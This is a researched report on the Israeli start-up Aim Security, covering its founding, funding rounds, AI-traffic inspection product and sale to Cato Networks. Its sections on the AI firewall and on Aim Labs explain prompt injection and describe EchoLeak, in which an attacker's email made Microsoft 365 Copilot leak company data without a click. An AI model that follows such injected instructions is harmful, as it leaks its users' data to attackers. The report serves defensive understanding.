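# Matan Getz and Aim Security: founding, funding, product and sale to Cato Networks

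## How Aim Security was founded and financed

Matan Getz, an Israeli security executive, co-founded Aim Security in Tel Aviv and was its chief executive. The company sold software that lets businesses control how their staff and developers use generative AI. Cato Networks, which runs a cloud service that carries and secures companies' network traffic, announced on 3 September 2025 that it had bought Aim (Cato Networks, 2025). Neither company disclosed the price.

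OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and employees soon began putting company data in their prompts (the text and any attached material that a user or program sends to a language model). ITPro's *How CISOs are navigating the “slippery” AI data protection problem* gives the typical example of a worker who has a customer file of 100 gigabytes or more and asks the chatbot which of those customers the company has a sales strategy for. In Security Boulevard's *Aim Security to Limit Exposure of Sensitive Data to Generative AI Services* (2024), Getz described employers' fear that the provider might train a later model on the contents of a prompt, and that anyone might then extract them. Providers generally promised not to do this, but many organisations wanted more control than a promise gave them.

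The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security and the usual buyer of Aim's product, had to decide whether to allow or block the chatbots. Samsung, Apple and Verizon restricted them, according to the security vendor Nudge Security. Staff who kept using them anyway created what the industry calls shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Many CISOs already had data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving an organisation and can block it. Getz based his case for a new company on the claim that DLP could not handle prompts.

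Aim's launch publicity relied on a 2023 McKinsey survey, whose figures also appear in CTech's *Aim Security raises $10 million to secure GenAI enterprise adoption*. A third of respondents regularly used generative AI in at least one business function. According to Aim, 53% considered cybersecurity the most acute risk of adopting it, while only 38% of those whose organisations had adopted it said they could mitigate the risks.

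### The founders

Getz came to Aim from Israeli military intelligence. In January 2024 he told FinSMEs, a start-up funding news site, that he had gone through Talpiot, a selective military leadership programme, and served as deputy CISO of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). He said he had also been a chief information officer in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit that many Israeli security founders come from, where he led a research and development division of 150 engineers. His author biography in Dark Reading, *Matan Getz*, also lists the Israel Defense Prize. YL Ventures, the venture capital firm that first backed Aim, wrote that he had spent a decade in the IDF.

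All of this comes from Getz himself, an investor in his company, or the kind of biography that contributors usually supply themselves. One claim also changed between interviews. In January 2024, Getz said that he had built the military's largest "data science defensive AI project". That June, he told FinSMEs (2024) that he and his co-founder had built "one of the largest" such projects for Unit 8200.

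Getz founded Aim with Adir Gruss, its chief technology officer. The Org's *Adir G*, a career profile, lists Gruss as a security researcher, team leader and director of a research and development department in the IDF, then as field CTO at Laminar, where he worked on solution engineering and product strategy. Laminar made software for data security posture management, which finds where a company keeps sensitive data in the cloud and checks how well the company protects it. Rubrik (2023) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Laminar, which confirms Laminar's business but not Gruss's role there. Getz is the only source for the claims that Gruss had won awards for his research (Getz named none), had commanded the IDF's "most elite cybersecurity course" and had "pioneered" Laminar's market.

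### When the company began

Cato gave 2022 as Aim's founding year when it bought the company. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Aim Security raises $18M to bolster generative AI security* (2024), ITPro's *Cato Networks buys AI security startup Aim Security in debut acquisition*, Preqin's *Aim Security Ltd* and the World Economic Forum's *Aim Security* give the same year. The Preqin and World Economic Forum profiles also record an earlier name, Haka Security.

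Getz told FinSMEs in June 2024 that he had co-founded the company in 2023, which fits his remark to the same site in January that Aim was less than a year old. But after the sale, Getz (2025) wrote in *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!* that Aim's first software engineers had arrived in November 2022, fourteen months before the January interview. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gave the founding year as 2023 in *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* and as 2022 in its report on the sale by Lennon (2025), *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*.

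The most precise date is 1 June 2022, when the company was incorporated, according to the Israeli companies registrar entry in Startupim's database profile, *Aim Security*. Elsewhere, the same page gives the founding date as January 2024, the month of the public launch. The registrar entry does not show when the founders settled on generative AI, since it lists the company's purpose as any lawful business. Getz may have been dating the company from when he and Gruss committed to AI security, but he did not say so in either interview or in the 2025 post, so the conflict between the dates remains unresolved.

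### The argument against blocking AI

In *Introducing Aim*, Getz (2024) explained why he started the company, writing that he and Gruss had watched security professionals respond warily to generative AI and found it "unbearable" that fear or misunderstanding might curtail it. The post is dated October 2024 but mentions only the first funding round, so it was probably written before June of that year. Across the post and his interviews, Getz argues that employees will use generative AI whatever the security team decides, and that companies that block it fall behind. He also argues that the tools CISOs already own, especially DLP, cannot analyse prompts, so CISOs need a product built for the purpose.

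Getz called the adoption of generative AI "unstoppable", and people outside Aim said similar things. Hudson, who questioned a panel of CISOs from US financial institutions, told ITPro that staff find a workaround as soon as a business says no or blocks a platform. Trend Micro, an established security vendor, warned that bans could make shadow AI a worse problem than any earlier kind of unapproved software. Itamar Golan of Aim's rival Prompt Security told VentureBeat that early customers often discovered dozens of unmanaged AI services in use.

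This is decent evidence that some employees get around bans, but not that bans fail to reduce use, since none of these people compared use before and after a ban. Trend Micro itself advised companies that ban unapproved AI to back the ban with detection and possibly blocking. Aim sold software that showed CISOs in real time which AI applications their employees were using, and seeing an application is a large step toward blocking it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a written policy alone will not stop employees.

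In its June 2024 funding announcement, Aim Security said CISOs had to choose between blocking AI entirely, which would hurt the business, and allowing it, which would put the organisation at risk. The World Economic Forum (2023), which sells no security software, also wanted CISOs to become "business enablers" while keeping adoption secure. Elie AbenMoha, CISO of a large media company and an Aim customer, called the technology "truly revolutionary" for daily productivity. None of them estimated how much a ban would harm a business, and the harm surely differs between a media company and a clinic with little use for chatbots and much to lose from a leak.

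The dilemma also leaves out the option of giving employees private AI services that the security team can monitor. A practitioner recommended this in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, along with increased DLP and data classification. The practitioner agreed with Getz that strong guardrails work better than blanket bans over the long term, but did not call for a new class of product. Aim took a similar approach with at least one customer. Chowdhry (2024), in *Aim Security*, quoted Sarah Hendrickson, CISO of the health company Cerebral, as saying that Aim had checked for leaks to public tools and "provided a secure alternative".

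The claim about DLP is the most technical part of the case and the most important. Getz told Security Boulevard that existing DLP tools could not identify sensitive data in prompts, and four months later he told FinSMEs that the major DLP vendors could not "see and analyze at a prompt level". The difficulty is real, because DLP does best with data that has a recognisable form, such as card numbers or documents that someone has labelled confidential. If an employee describes an unannounced merger in two sentences of plain English, DLP has little to match. Aim used a language model to examine the prompt.

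The gap between Aim and traditional data loss prevention (DLP) vendors was narrower than Getz made it sound. Security Boulevard described Aim's own platform as providing DLP capabilities using language models, which makes it a new method of DLP as much as a replacement. Getz conceded in January 2024 that traditional vendors were trying to adjust their products quickly. Ofer Schreiber, a senior partner at YL Ventures, referred in Aim Security's June announcement to "established vendors with partial solutions", which implies that their products solved some of the problem. Getz gave no detection rates for Aim's software or anyone else's in either FinSMEs interview.

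Yair Grindlinger, who had worked in the DLP business as senior vice president of product at the security vendor Proofpoint, said in a testimonial reproduced by Chowdhry that the older tools could not secure companies' proprietary data in the age of generative AI. Startup Intros' *Series A funding round for Aim Security raising $18M in June 2024* (2024) also lists him as an angel investor, someone who invests personal money.

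From this, Getz concluded that securing generative AI "requires more than a new feature in a generic security tool". He compared generative AI to cloud computing, which had produced its own security companies. In the launch announcement, which appears in full in CIO Influence's *Aim Security Raises $10Million to Secure Generative AI Enterprise Adoption*, he said that generative AI likewise required "an entirely new approach". One objection is that the large vendors already had the customers and could add the feature once they understood it.

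Much of the later market went that way. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Jonathan Care, a KuppingerCole analyst who had earlier defined the fraud-prevention market at Gartner. Care expected larger platforms to absorb AI model scanning and most of AI security posture management, which checks models and AI projects for weaknesses before use. He said that standalone detection of prompt injection was "on borrowed time". In a prompt injection attack, text given to a model carries instructions that turn it against its operator or user. Care made one exception, for products that decide at runtime what an AI agent (a language-model system that takes actions as well as answering) may do and on whose behalf.

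Care was making a forecast almost three years after Aim's launch. Getz could have been right about 2023, because a start-up can build what the incumbents lack and still become part of another company's platform, as Aim did. But Getz's argument does not establish that the new capability had to come from a separate company. He was selling a solution to the problem he described, as were Golan and, in their own ways, Trend Micro and Nudge Security. The World Economic Forum and the practitioner at the Cloud Security Alliance support Getz's doubts about blocking. His claim that DLP was inadequate had support mainly from his own customers and backers.

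### The seed round

Start-ups usually raise money in stages, beginning with a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, which typically funds building a product. The next stage, a Series A, typically funds expansion once the product has customers. Aim announced its $10 million seed round on 31 January 2024, the day it came out of stealth, the period when a start-up works without publicity. SecurityWeek described the investment as a bet that companies would pay for new tools to deal with the spread of generative AI.

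YL Ventures, which invests only in cybersecurity companies, led the round. Other investors named in Aim's announcement were Cyber Club London, the founders of the cloud security company Wiz, and angel investors from Google, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks. Getz gave FinSMEs a longer list that included Operator Partners, Wiz's chief executive Assaf Rappaport, and Shmil Levy, whom he described as founding partner of Sequoia Israel. Startupim's *Aim Security* also lists Yinon Costica, a second Wiz founder.

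Schreiber (2024) gave YL's reasons the same day in *Ushering in the Next Revolution*. He wrote that the firm had met a number of would-be founders in this field. He preferred Getz and Gruss because they wanted to build a large company rather than a narrow tool, and because they adapted quickly to what they heard in calls with CISOs from YL's network. He thought other teams were pursuing the fashionable parts of the subject while these two worked on lasting problems such as compliance, access management and data protection. He added that Aim had won customers before its launch. Most of these reasons are judgements of character and ambition, and Schreiber gave no figures for sales or usage.

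When war broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, Aim was less than four months from its launch. Most of its employees had served in Israeli intelligence units, and almost all of them, including both founders, reported at once for reserve duty while keeping the start-up going, according to Schreiber. He did not say how long they served.

Four customers endorsed Aim at the launch, including Hendrickson and AbenMoha. The other two were Drew Robertson, CISO of the lender Finance of America, and Israel Bryski, CISO of the investment firm MIO Partners. Robertson liked that Aim covered public applications, company chatbots and the lender's own software. In the announcement, carried by CIO Influence, Bryski said Aim gave his team "complete visibility of employee GenAI usage" and had helped MIO's internal committee shape its AI strategy. Aim chose to publish these endorsements, but they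 come from named executives and show that regulated financial firms were using the product by January 2024.

### The Series A

Aim announced an $18 million Series A on 17 June 2024, bringing its total funding to $28 million. Canaan Partners, an early-stage venture capital firm, led the round, and YL Ventures invested again. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Canaan, published the same figures. Joydeep Bhattacharyya, a general partner at Canaan, attributed the investment to Aim's "rare combination of expertise, customer-centric ethos and impressive revenue growth". Getz told FinSMEs that revenue had risen significantly in the preceding months. Neither man gave a number, and impressive growth from a few early customers can still be small in absolute terms.

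Most of the customers Getz named in June were ones he had named in January. He said that Finance of America and MIO had adopted the platform and that Aim had "partnered with" Mitsubishi, which doesn't specify which Mitsubishi company he meant or what it bought. He claimed that the platform let thousands of employees use hundreds of AI applications securely. He also spoke of "hundreds of customers, prospects and partners", a total that doesn't show how many were paying customers. Aim planned to spend the money on product development and worldwide sales. Asked separately about his medium-term plans, Getz said that Aim intended to step up its sales expansion in the United States.

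Aim Security called the deal "among the fastest Series A rounds in cybersecurity history" but named no other rounds for comparison, and the claim depends on the starting date. The Series A came four and a half months after Aim's January launch, or "less than five months" according to CTech's *Aim Security closes $18 million Series A to secure GenAI enterprise adoption*. It came about nineteen months after the first engineers arrived, by Getz's later account, and just over two years after incorporation. Aim announced its seed round in January, but investors often commit their money well before a start-up makes it public.

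Aim's announcements of the two rounds give no valuation, and Startup Intros lists none. Without one, there is no way to tell what share of the company the founders kept or how much the investors later made.

Aim Security raised its $18 million Series A in June 2024, the date SiliconANGLE (2025) gave in its report on the sale. Lennon mistakenly dated the round to June 2025, although SecurityWeek had itself reported it a year earlier. Canaan had therefore held its shares for more than fourteen months when Cato bought the company, rather than the less than three months that Lennon's date implies.

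## How the product inspected and controlled the use of AI

When Cato Networks announced its purchase of Aim in September 2025, it listed three uses for the single detection engine Aim was selling. The product monitored employees' use of outside AI tools, for example when a salesperson pasted a customer list into ChatGPT. Its AI Firewall protected AI applications and agents that customers built themselves, such as a lender's loan assistant that a stranger tries to talk into revealing another applicant's file. Before an application went live, AI security posture management (AI-SPM) could scan for problems such as hidden malicious behaviour in a model that a data science team had downloaded.

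Most of the public detail about how the product works dates from after the sale. Aim's web pages are short and promotional, while Cato's 2026 documentation gives step-by-step instructions for the successor, Cato AI Security. The two products share some technology, since in 2026 Cato still had customers enter "aim" as the guardrail type when they connected an application. But Cato added features, so its documentation is not proof of what Aim offered in 2024.

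### Employees using outside AI tools

A CISO first needs to know which AI tools employees use. According to Aim Security's *Aim for End-Users*, a 2025 product page, the software found web applications, assistants embedded in other programs, and coding tools, but Aim did not explain how. Cato Networks' *What is Shadow AI Discovery* (2026) says that Cato recognises AI services in a company's network traffic from their domains, technical signatures and patterns of behaviour. Cato records who used which service, from where and how often. It does not read prompts at this stage or block anything by default, so a CISO might learn that forty people in finance use an unapproved chatbot, but not what they typed.

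To read a prompt, the software has to get between the employee and the AI service. In December 2025, Cato Networks' *AI Security for End Users* listed a browser extension, a network proxy and read-only connections to a customer's existing systems as ways to do this. Cato Networks' *What is the AI Security Browser Plugin* (2026) describes a plugin for Chrome, Edge and other Chromium-based browsers. The plugin extracts the prompt from the web page's traffic and sends it to Cato for inspection before the AI service receives it. Cato recommends it for devices that a company manages but whose traffic does not always pass through Cato, such as contractors' laptops. The plugin doesn't cover AI programs that run outside the browser.

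The network proxy, a server that receives traffic on its way to the internet and forwards it, can cover those programs too, as long as their traffic goes through Cato. Websites encrypt their traffic, so the proxy has to decrypt prompts to inspect them, which is called TLS inspection. According to Cato Networks' *Working with the User Interaction Policy* (2026), prompts are not inspected if a customer turns TLS inspection off for the whole account. If it is on, the AI rules override any exemption for a particular application, so an exemption meant to keep traffic private does not protect prompts covered by an AI rule.

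The engine then compares the prompt with the customer's policy. According to Cato Networks' *Configuring AI Security Engine Profiles* (2026), a policy rule relies on detectors, each of which looks for one kind of content, such as email addresses or sensitive business information. The administrator groups detectors into a profile, sets the confidence level required for each to report a match, and lists words to ignore, such as the company's own name.

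Some detectors look for specific items, and others judge the meaning of an exchange. Getz's case against DLP depended on judging meaning, but in 2026 customers could write their own detectors only with text patterns. Cato Networks' *Best Practices for AI Engine* (2026) lists custom detectors for topic and intent as coming soon. A company could write a detector for the format of its account numbers, but it had to rely on Cato's ready-made detectors to catch discussion of an unannounced merger.

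If a prompt matches, the rule can block it before it reaches the AI vendor, let it through and log it, or mask the sensitive part and send the rest. With masking, an employee can get help with a letter to a client without giving the chatbot the client's name. Not every detector supports masking, so the administrator decides in advance whether the software should block or only log a prompt it cannot mask. The employee may also see a notice explaining what happened. When Cato connects to an AI service through its API, the interface that lets one program call another, the rules can only monitor.

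Aim's 2025 page also advertised a chat portal where employees could use several models. A CISO who blocked a public chatbot could send staff there instead, much as Cerebral's CISO had described.

### Guards for applications the customer builds

When a company builds its own AI assistant, its software exchanges prompts and responses with a language model, which another company often hosts. The AI Firewall compared this traffic with the customer's policy and acted on the result. Aim Security's *AI-Firewall*, an undated product page, lists leaks of sensitive data, prompt injection and harmful content as the firewall's targets.

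Prompt injection is the hardest of these to define in a rule. The attacker may type the hostile instruction into the chat or leave it in a document that the model will later read for another user. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. A guard therefore has to judge whether a passage contains instructions to the model, which an attacker can phrase in countless ways.

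Cato Networks' *Working with AI Security Guards* (2026) describes two ways to connect a guard. In proxy mode, the application sends its requests to the guard, which checks them and forwards them to the model provider. In API mode, the application gets a verdict from the guard and contacts the provider itself. API mode works with more kinds of system but relies on the customer's own code to enforce the verdict. Proxy mode works only with the request formats and providers Cato supports, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's Bedrock, and the guard can inspect responses only where Cato supports it.

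Aim's own version appears in the documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to the customer's chosen model provider. LiteLLM's page on Aim Security is undated, but its sample configuration names a GPT-6 model, so someone edited it after the sale. The page shows how Aim's guard worked with LiteLLM, but not when each feature became available.

The customer created a guard in Aim's application, chose which detections to turn on, set a threshold for each and added a few lines to LiteLLM's configuration file. Different users could have different policies. In LiteLLM's sample test, the guard blocks a message containing an email address and allows a question about the weather. The error message repeats the address, so an application that logs its errors would store the data that the guard had blocked. By default, the guard skipped text that an application sent for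 embedding, the conversion of text into numbers that software can search, so a company that indexed its internal documents this way had to turn inspection on to have them checked.

### When the guard makes its check

LiteLLM's *Guardrails* (2026) describes checks that run before, during or after the call to the model, and a mode that only logs. It lists the three checks for Aim, but not the logging mode. The choice of mode matters most for data that should never leave the company.

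In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a support assistant on another company's model, with a guard set to catch card numbers. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice and includes her full card number.

| When the guard checks | What the model provider receives | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call, with blocking | Nothing | A refusal |
| Before the call, with masking | Her complaint without the card number | A reply, after a short extra wait |
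| During the call | Her whole message | A refusal, and she never sees the model's reply |
| After the call | Her whole message | A refusal once the model has finished |
| Logging only | Her whole message | The usual reply |

A check during the call saves time because the guard and the model work at the same time. LiteLLM holds back the reply until the guard has finished, but by then the provider already has any card number in the message, so it is too late for the guard to mask anything. Fiddler AI, another vendor whose guard works with LiteLLM, tells its customers that a check during the call can only accept or reject a message.

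A check made only after the call can stop the assistant from repeating the card number, but it also comes too late to keep the number from the provider, which may have stored it. Checks after the call are useful for problems that begin in the reply, such as the assistant giving out another customer's address. LiteLLM's sample configuration for Aim includes checks both before and after the call.

The protection also depends on the type of connection. In proxy mode, the customer's message reaches the guard before the provider, unless the developers have left another route open. In API mode, the retailer's code has to send the message to the guard first and then apply the guard's decision. If the code calls the model first, the card number reaches the provider regardless of the policy.

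LiteLLM's page on Aim shows the guard blocking messages but not masking them. Cato's later material describes masking in applications that customers build. A customer quoted in Cato Networks' *AI Security for Applications* (2026) put the product in front of a customer-facing agent to mask sensitive data that people typed into the chat by mistake.

Checking a message before it reached the model still sent any card number in it to one outside company, Aim, because LiteLLM passed messages to Aim's servers by default. A retailer that could not accept this could run its own copy of the inspection software, called an Outpost. Cato Networks' *Configuring AI Security Outposts* (2026) describes a version in which prompts stay in the customer's environment and Cato receives only the metadata it needs for monitoring and management. The customer needs a separate licence, a cluster of servers and possibly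 graphics processors to run it. Cato advises customers to use an Outpost only when they have to.

### Checks before deployment

AI-SPM looked for problems that a customer could fix before anyone used the application. According to Aim Security's *AI-SPM*, a 2025 product page, the software listed a company's models, agents and notebooks (the documents in which data scientists write and run code). It also checked AI projects against rules and standards such as the EU AI Act, and attacked the customer's models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. If red-teaming showed that the retailer's assistant would reveal other people's orders, the developers could remove its access to those orders, which would be safer than relying on a guard to catch every such reply.

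Aim scanned AI models by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and tracing what they did. Its most distinctive technical claim in this area was that this exposed backdoors missed by conventional scanners, which examine a model's files without running them. The claim is plausible for malicious code that acts as soon as the model loads. A backdoor that waits for a particular phrase is harder to detect this way, because the scan would have to supply the phrase. Aim described the method as "patent-pending", and its page includes no results.

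### From chatbots to agents

Aim's publicity in January 2024 was mostly about employees and chatbots, but by that November Getz was also talking about agents. On 13 November he spoke in Geneva on a panel called "The Emerging Challenges of AI Agents". The World Economic Forum's transcript, *Defending the Digital Mind, The Emerging Challenges of AI Agents*, names him as Aim's speaker. Aim Security's *Reflections from the WEF Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity 2024* has no byline, but it describes speaking on that panel in the first person, so the post is his.

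Getz recommended that security leaders write clear policies on which uses of agents they allow, identify the sensitive data that agents train on or can reach, and deploy guardrails to prevent attacks and leaks. His reasons, as he had explained on the panel, were that an agent may carry out a financial transaction with no human to confirm it and can behave unpredictably when someone manipulates it. An agent is also most useful when it has access to sensitive data, which is when a mistake does the most harm.

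Companies commonly let an agent inherit all the permissions of the employee who created it, and Getz doubted that this was right for software that runs by itself and at scale. He also wanted each agent to have a narrow purpose, someone accountable for it and a record that others could audit. He said these measures would put a company on the right path, but he was not sure they would make an agent secure.

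When asked how to keep agents to their intended behaviour, Getz called for real-time guardrails and said, "this is exactly what we do". A company can write a policy or reduce an agent's permissions without buying guardrails, though an inventory like Aim's would help it find the agents. Reducing permissions may also be more effective than guardrails, because it can prevent an agent from opening files that it might otherwise leak. Getz acknowledged that it was hard to write rules that contain an agent but still let it do its job.

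Aim Security's *Enterprise-Grade Security for Your AI Agents*, a product page from 2025, advertised an inventory of agents, logs of their reasoning and tool use, and guards that could block an unauthorised action. A guard on a chatbot checks only text, but a guard on an agent that can issue refunds must also check whether the company would want a particular refund issued. By late 2026, Cato Networks' *AI Security* treated agents as a separate use alongside employees and applications. It also promoted AgentSense, which traces whether untrusted content has influenced an agent's planned action. Cato's own laboratory developed AgentSense after the sale, so it is not evidence of what Aim could do in 2024.

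### Aim Labs and EchoLeak

Aim's research team, Aim Labs, looked for flaws in other companies' AI products. Its best-known finding was EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker's email could make Copilot leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

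Gruss said he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw responsibly and said its customers were unaffected. Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison described it as an extended variant of prompt injection attacks already seen in a dozen products.

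Finding a critical flaw in a product that Microsoft had tried to protect took skill, and Microsoft's response makes the discovery the best outside evidence of the team's ability. It doesn't show how well Aim's own product worked, because a researcher needs to find only one successful attack, while a guard has to recognise attacks it has never seen without stopping ordinary work. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's defences had failed because "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big", and Aim's guards faced the same difficulty. He thought the lasting solution was to redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Aim was offering its clients protection in the meantime.

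### How well the product worked

Cato Networks' *Why AI security policies may not be enforced* (2026) describes a gap in coverage in which a customer's policy covered both ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot but worked only on ChatGPT. Copilot sent prompts over a type of connection that Cato's Browser Extension did not route through Cato, so the engine never inspected them. The case shows that a policy can cover an application without its prompts being inspected, though it dates from after the sale and involves the extension, which is a different product from the AI Security plugin.

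The engine also makes mistakes on the prompts it inspects. Cato tells administrators that lowering the confidence setting catches more risks but produces more false alarms and leaves them more to review. Some risks appear only over several messages, as when an employee discloses a secret a little at a time. Cato says the engine takes earlier messages into account, and advises customers to test it on whole conversations.

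Because most prompts are harmless, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented rates, that one prompt in 1,000 contains something sensitive, and that a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Over ten million prompts, it would catch 9,500 sensitive ones, miss 500 and wrongly flag 99,900, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. A customer that only logs matches might tolerate this, but one that blocks them would wrongly interrupt staff almost 100,000 times.

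Neither Aim nor Cato gives actual error rates in its product pages or documentation. Cato advertises "minimal false positives" without a number. Aim's 2025 page for employee use displays its own figures of 300,000 AI users and ten million AI interactions, beside a link to a case study of its customer MIO Partners. Aim doesn't say whether the figures describe one customer or all of them, or what period they cover. They measure how much the product was used, not how accurately it detected leaks. Aim also cited its inclusion in research by the analyst firm Gartner, but this was a listing rather than a test of accuracy.

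None of the companies cites an independent test of the engine's accuracy, though a customer may have run one privately. Cato leaves much of the testing to its customers. *Testing Engine Profiles in the Playground* (Cato Networks, 2026) describes a simulator in which an administrator can try prompts against a policy before enforcing it. Cato's ready-made scenarios can show that a detector is switched on and recognises typical cases. A customer would need to label a large set of its own prompts by hand to estimate how many sensitive ones the detector misses.

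## The sale to Cato Networks and the reported price

Shlomo Kramer and Gur Shatz founded Cato Networks in 2015. Kramer had already co-founded two Israeli security companies, Check Point and Imperva, and Shatz had worked with him at Imperva, according to Wrobel's Times of Israel report, *Israeli cyber unicorn Cato snaps up Tel Aviv AI security startup*. By September 2025, Cato employed 1,400 people, half of them in Israel, and had raised $1.1 billion, according to *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million* in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Aim was Cato's first acquisition.

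Cato sells a type of cloud service called secure access service edge (SASE). A customer's offices, laptops and cloud servers all connect to the provider's network, which checks their traffic against the customer's rules before forwarding it. Without SASE, a company with twenty offices might install firewalls and other equipment in each one and make separate arrangements for staff working from home.

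Cato Networks announced the purchase on 3 September 2025. At the same time, it announced that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had passed $300 million and that Acrew Capital, a venture capital firm, had invested $50 million. The investment increased the financing round announced in June from $359 million to $409 million. Acrew invested on the same terms as the June investors and at the same valuation, which Calcalist and Wrobel both reported as $4.8 billion. Cato did not disclose the price of Aim or how it had paid. Calcalist remarked that the enlarged round was enough to cover the purchase, but Cato did not say that it had raised the money for this.

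### The estimates

Calcalist estimated the price at $300–350 million in cash and shares, though its headline gave only the top of that range. Wrobel cited an estimate of around $350 million, and SiliconANGLE gave $350 million as a reported figure, but neither named a source. PitchBook, which sells data on private businesses and deals, had the highest estimate, $375 million, according to Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025).

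These four reports could come from two original sources or only one. Calcalist gave no source for its estimate, and Wrobel and SiliconANGLE may have taken theirs from Calcalist or from the people who briefed it. PitchBook's figure is outside Calcalist's range, so PitchBook probably did not just copy Calcalist, but Globes did not explain how PitchBook reached its figure. No named person with knowledge of the contract has given a price.

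Payment in shares also makes the total price uncertain. Cato's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so anyone valuing them had to assume a price per share, presumably the one investors paid in June. Estimates based on the same amount of cash and number of shares could therefore still differ.

Neither company appears to have since published the price or the split between cash and shares. As a private company, Cato did not have to file the quarterly reports in which listed American companies account for acquisitions. Calcalist reported that Cato hoped to list on Nasdaq. A listing would require it to publish audited accounts, which might show what it paid for Aim.

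### What the estimates imply

A price of $300–375 million would be about 11 to 13 times the $28 million Aim had raised in two funding rounds. It would also be 6% to 8% of Cato's valuation, a large commitment for its first acquisition.

The first figure differs from the investors' return because they had to share the proceeds with the founders and any employees who owned stock or options. Nobody has published their stakes. If outside investors together owned a hypothetical 40% of Aim and Cato paid $350 million, they would have received $140 million, or five times what they put in. If they owned a hypothetical 60%, they would have received seven and a half times their investment. Seed investors probably did better per dollar than Series A investors, since early investors usually pay less for each share.

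The terms of the deal could change these results further. Investors in start-ups often have the right to recover their money before the founders receive anything. Buyers often hold back part of the price to cover later claims, or pay founders some of it only if they stay. Calcalist named the founders and the funds as the biggest beneficiaries of the sale but did not say how much any of them received.

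The percentage of Cato's valuation also does not show how much of Cato the sellers came to own, because they took part of the price in cash. If Cato had paid half of $350 million in shares at the June valuation of $4.8 billion, Aim's owners would have received shares worth about 3.6% of that valuation.

Calcalist reported that around 30 employees joined Cato, while Globes reported 40, so the estimated price per employee ranges from $7.5 million to $12.5 million. Comparing the price with Aim's revenue would be more useful, but Aim gave no revenue figure in its announcements.

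### How similar estimates compared with the accounts

Calcalist called Aim the fifth acquisition in the new field of AI security and gave prices for the other four. The buyers in those four deals were all listed companies that later reported on their purchases in public filings, so readers can check Calcalist's figures.

SentinelOne, an American security company, completed its purchase of Aim's rival Prompt Security two days after Cato's announcement. Calcalist's *This is our AI advantage* called it a $250 million deal. SentinelOne (2025) reported a total of $159.3 million, made up of $133.6 million in cash, $17.2 million in shares, $7.6 million held back against possible claims, and less than $1 million in employee options.

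The gap was wider for Apex Security, an Israeli start-up whose chief executive is Matan Derman, not Matan Getz. Calcalist reported the sale in *Tenable acquires Sam Altman-backed Apex for over $105 million*, and its later report on Aim rounded the price to $100 million. Tenable's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2025), lists a price of $47.8 million, after subtracting $2 million in cash that Apex held.

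Cisco did not publish a separate price for Robust Intelligence, which Calcalist said it had bought for $500 million. Cisco (2024) reported paying a total of $225 million for the companies it acquired in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2024. Cisco named two of them in its earnings release, Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, so Robust Intelligence must have cost less than $225 million by this measure. The $225 million figure was preliminary, but Cisco (2025) reported only $293 million for all its acquisitions over the nine months to April 2025, which also rules out a price of $500 million.

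Calcalist came closest with Protect AI, an American company. It gave the price as $700 million, while Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported $634.5 million.

| Company | Buyer | Sale completed | Calcalist's figure | Price in the buyer's filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Quarter to 26 October 2024 | $500 million | Less than $225 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | June 2025 | $100 million to over $105 million | $47.8 million |
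| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 22 July 2025 | $700 million | $634.5 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 5 September 2025 | $250 million | $159.3 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | Announced 3 September 2025 | $300–350 million | None published |

Part of the difference may arise because accountants exclude pay for staff's future work from the price of a company, while a newspaper may include it. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's staff new share awards worth $106.5 million to replace their old ones, but counted only $27.1 million of this in the price and treated the remaining $79.4 million as pay for future work. Including that $79.4 million brings the total to $713.9 million, close to Calcalist's $700 million.

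The same thing happened on a smaller scale in February 2024, when SentinelOne bought PingSafe, a cloud security company. SentinelOne recorded a price of $83 million and treated another $46.9 million in shares and options as later pay. Counting both amounts, one could reasonably call it a $130 million deal.

Retention pay might also explain much of the gap for Robust Intelligence. Cisco recorded $297 million of acquisition-related pay that quarter for all its recent acquisitions, but did not say how much was for Robust Intelligence. For Prompt Security and Apex, the buyers' accounts of the purchases do not show enough retention pay to explain the gap. The people who spoke to Calcalist may have included payments that depended on future events, or they may have overstated the prices, since founders and investors benefit from a reputation for selling at a high price.

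Calcalist's figure was higher than the buyer's in all four cases, which is a reason to treat $300–350 million as the upper end of what Cato may have recorded as the purchase price. If Calcalist overestimated Aim's price by similar proportions, a reported $350 million would correspond to a recorded price of anywhere from under $160 million to about $320 million. Four deals are too few to correct the estimate reliably, and Calcalist could have been exactly right about Aim.

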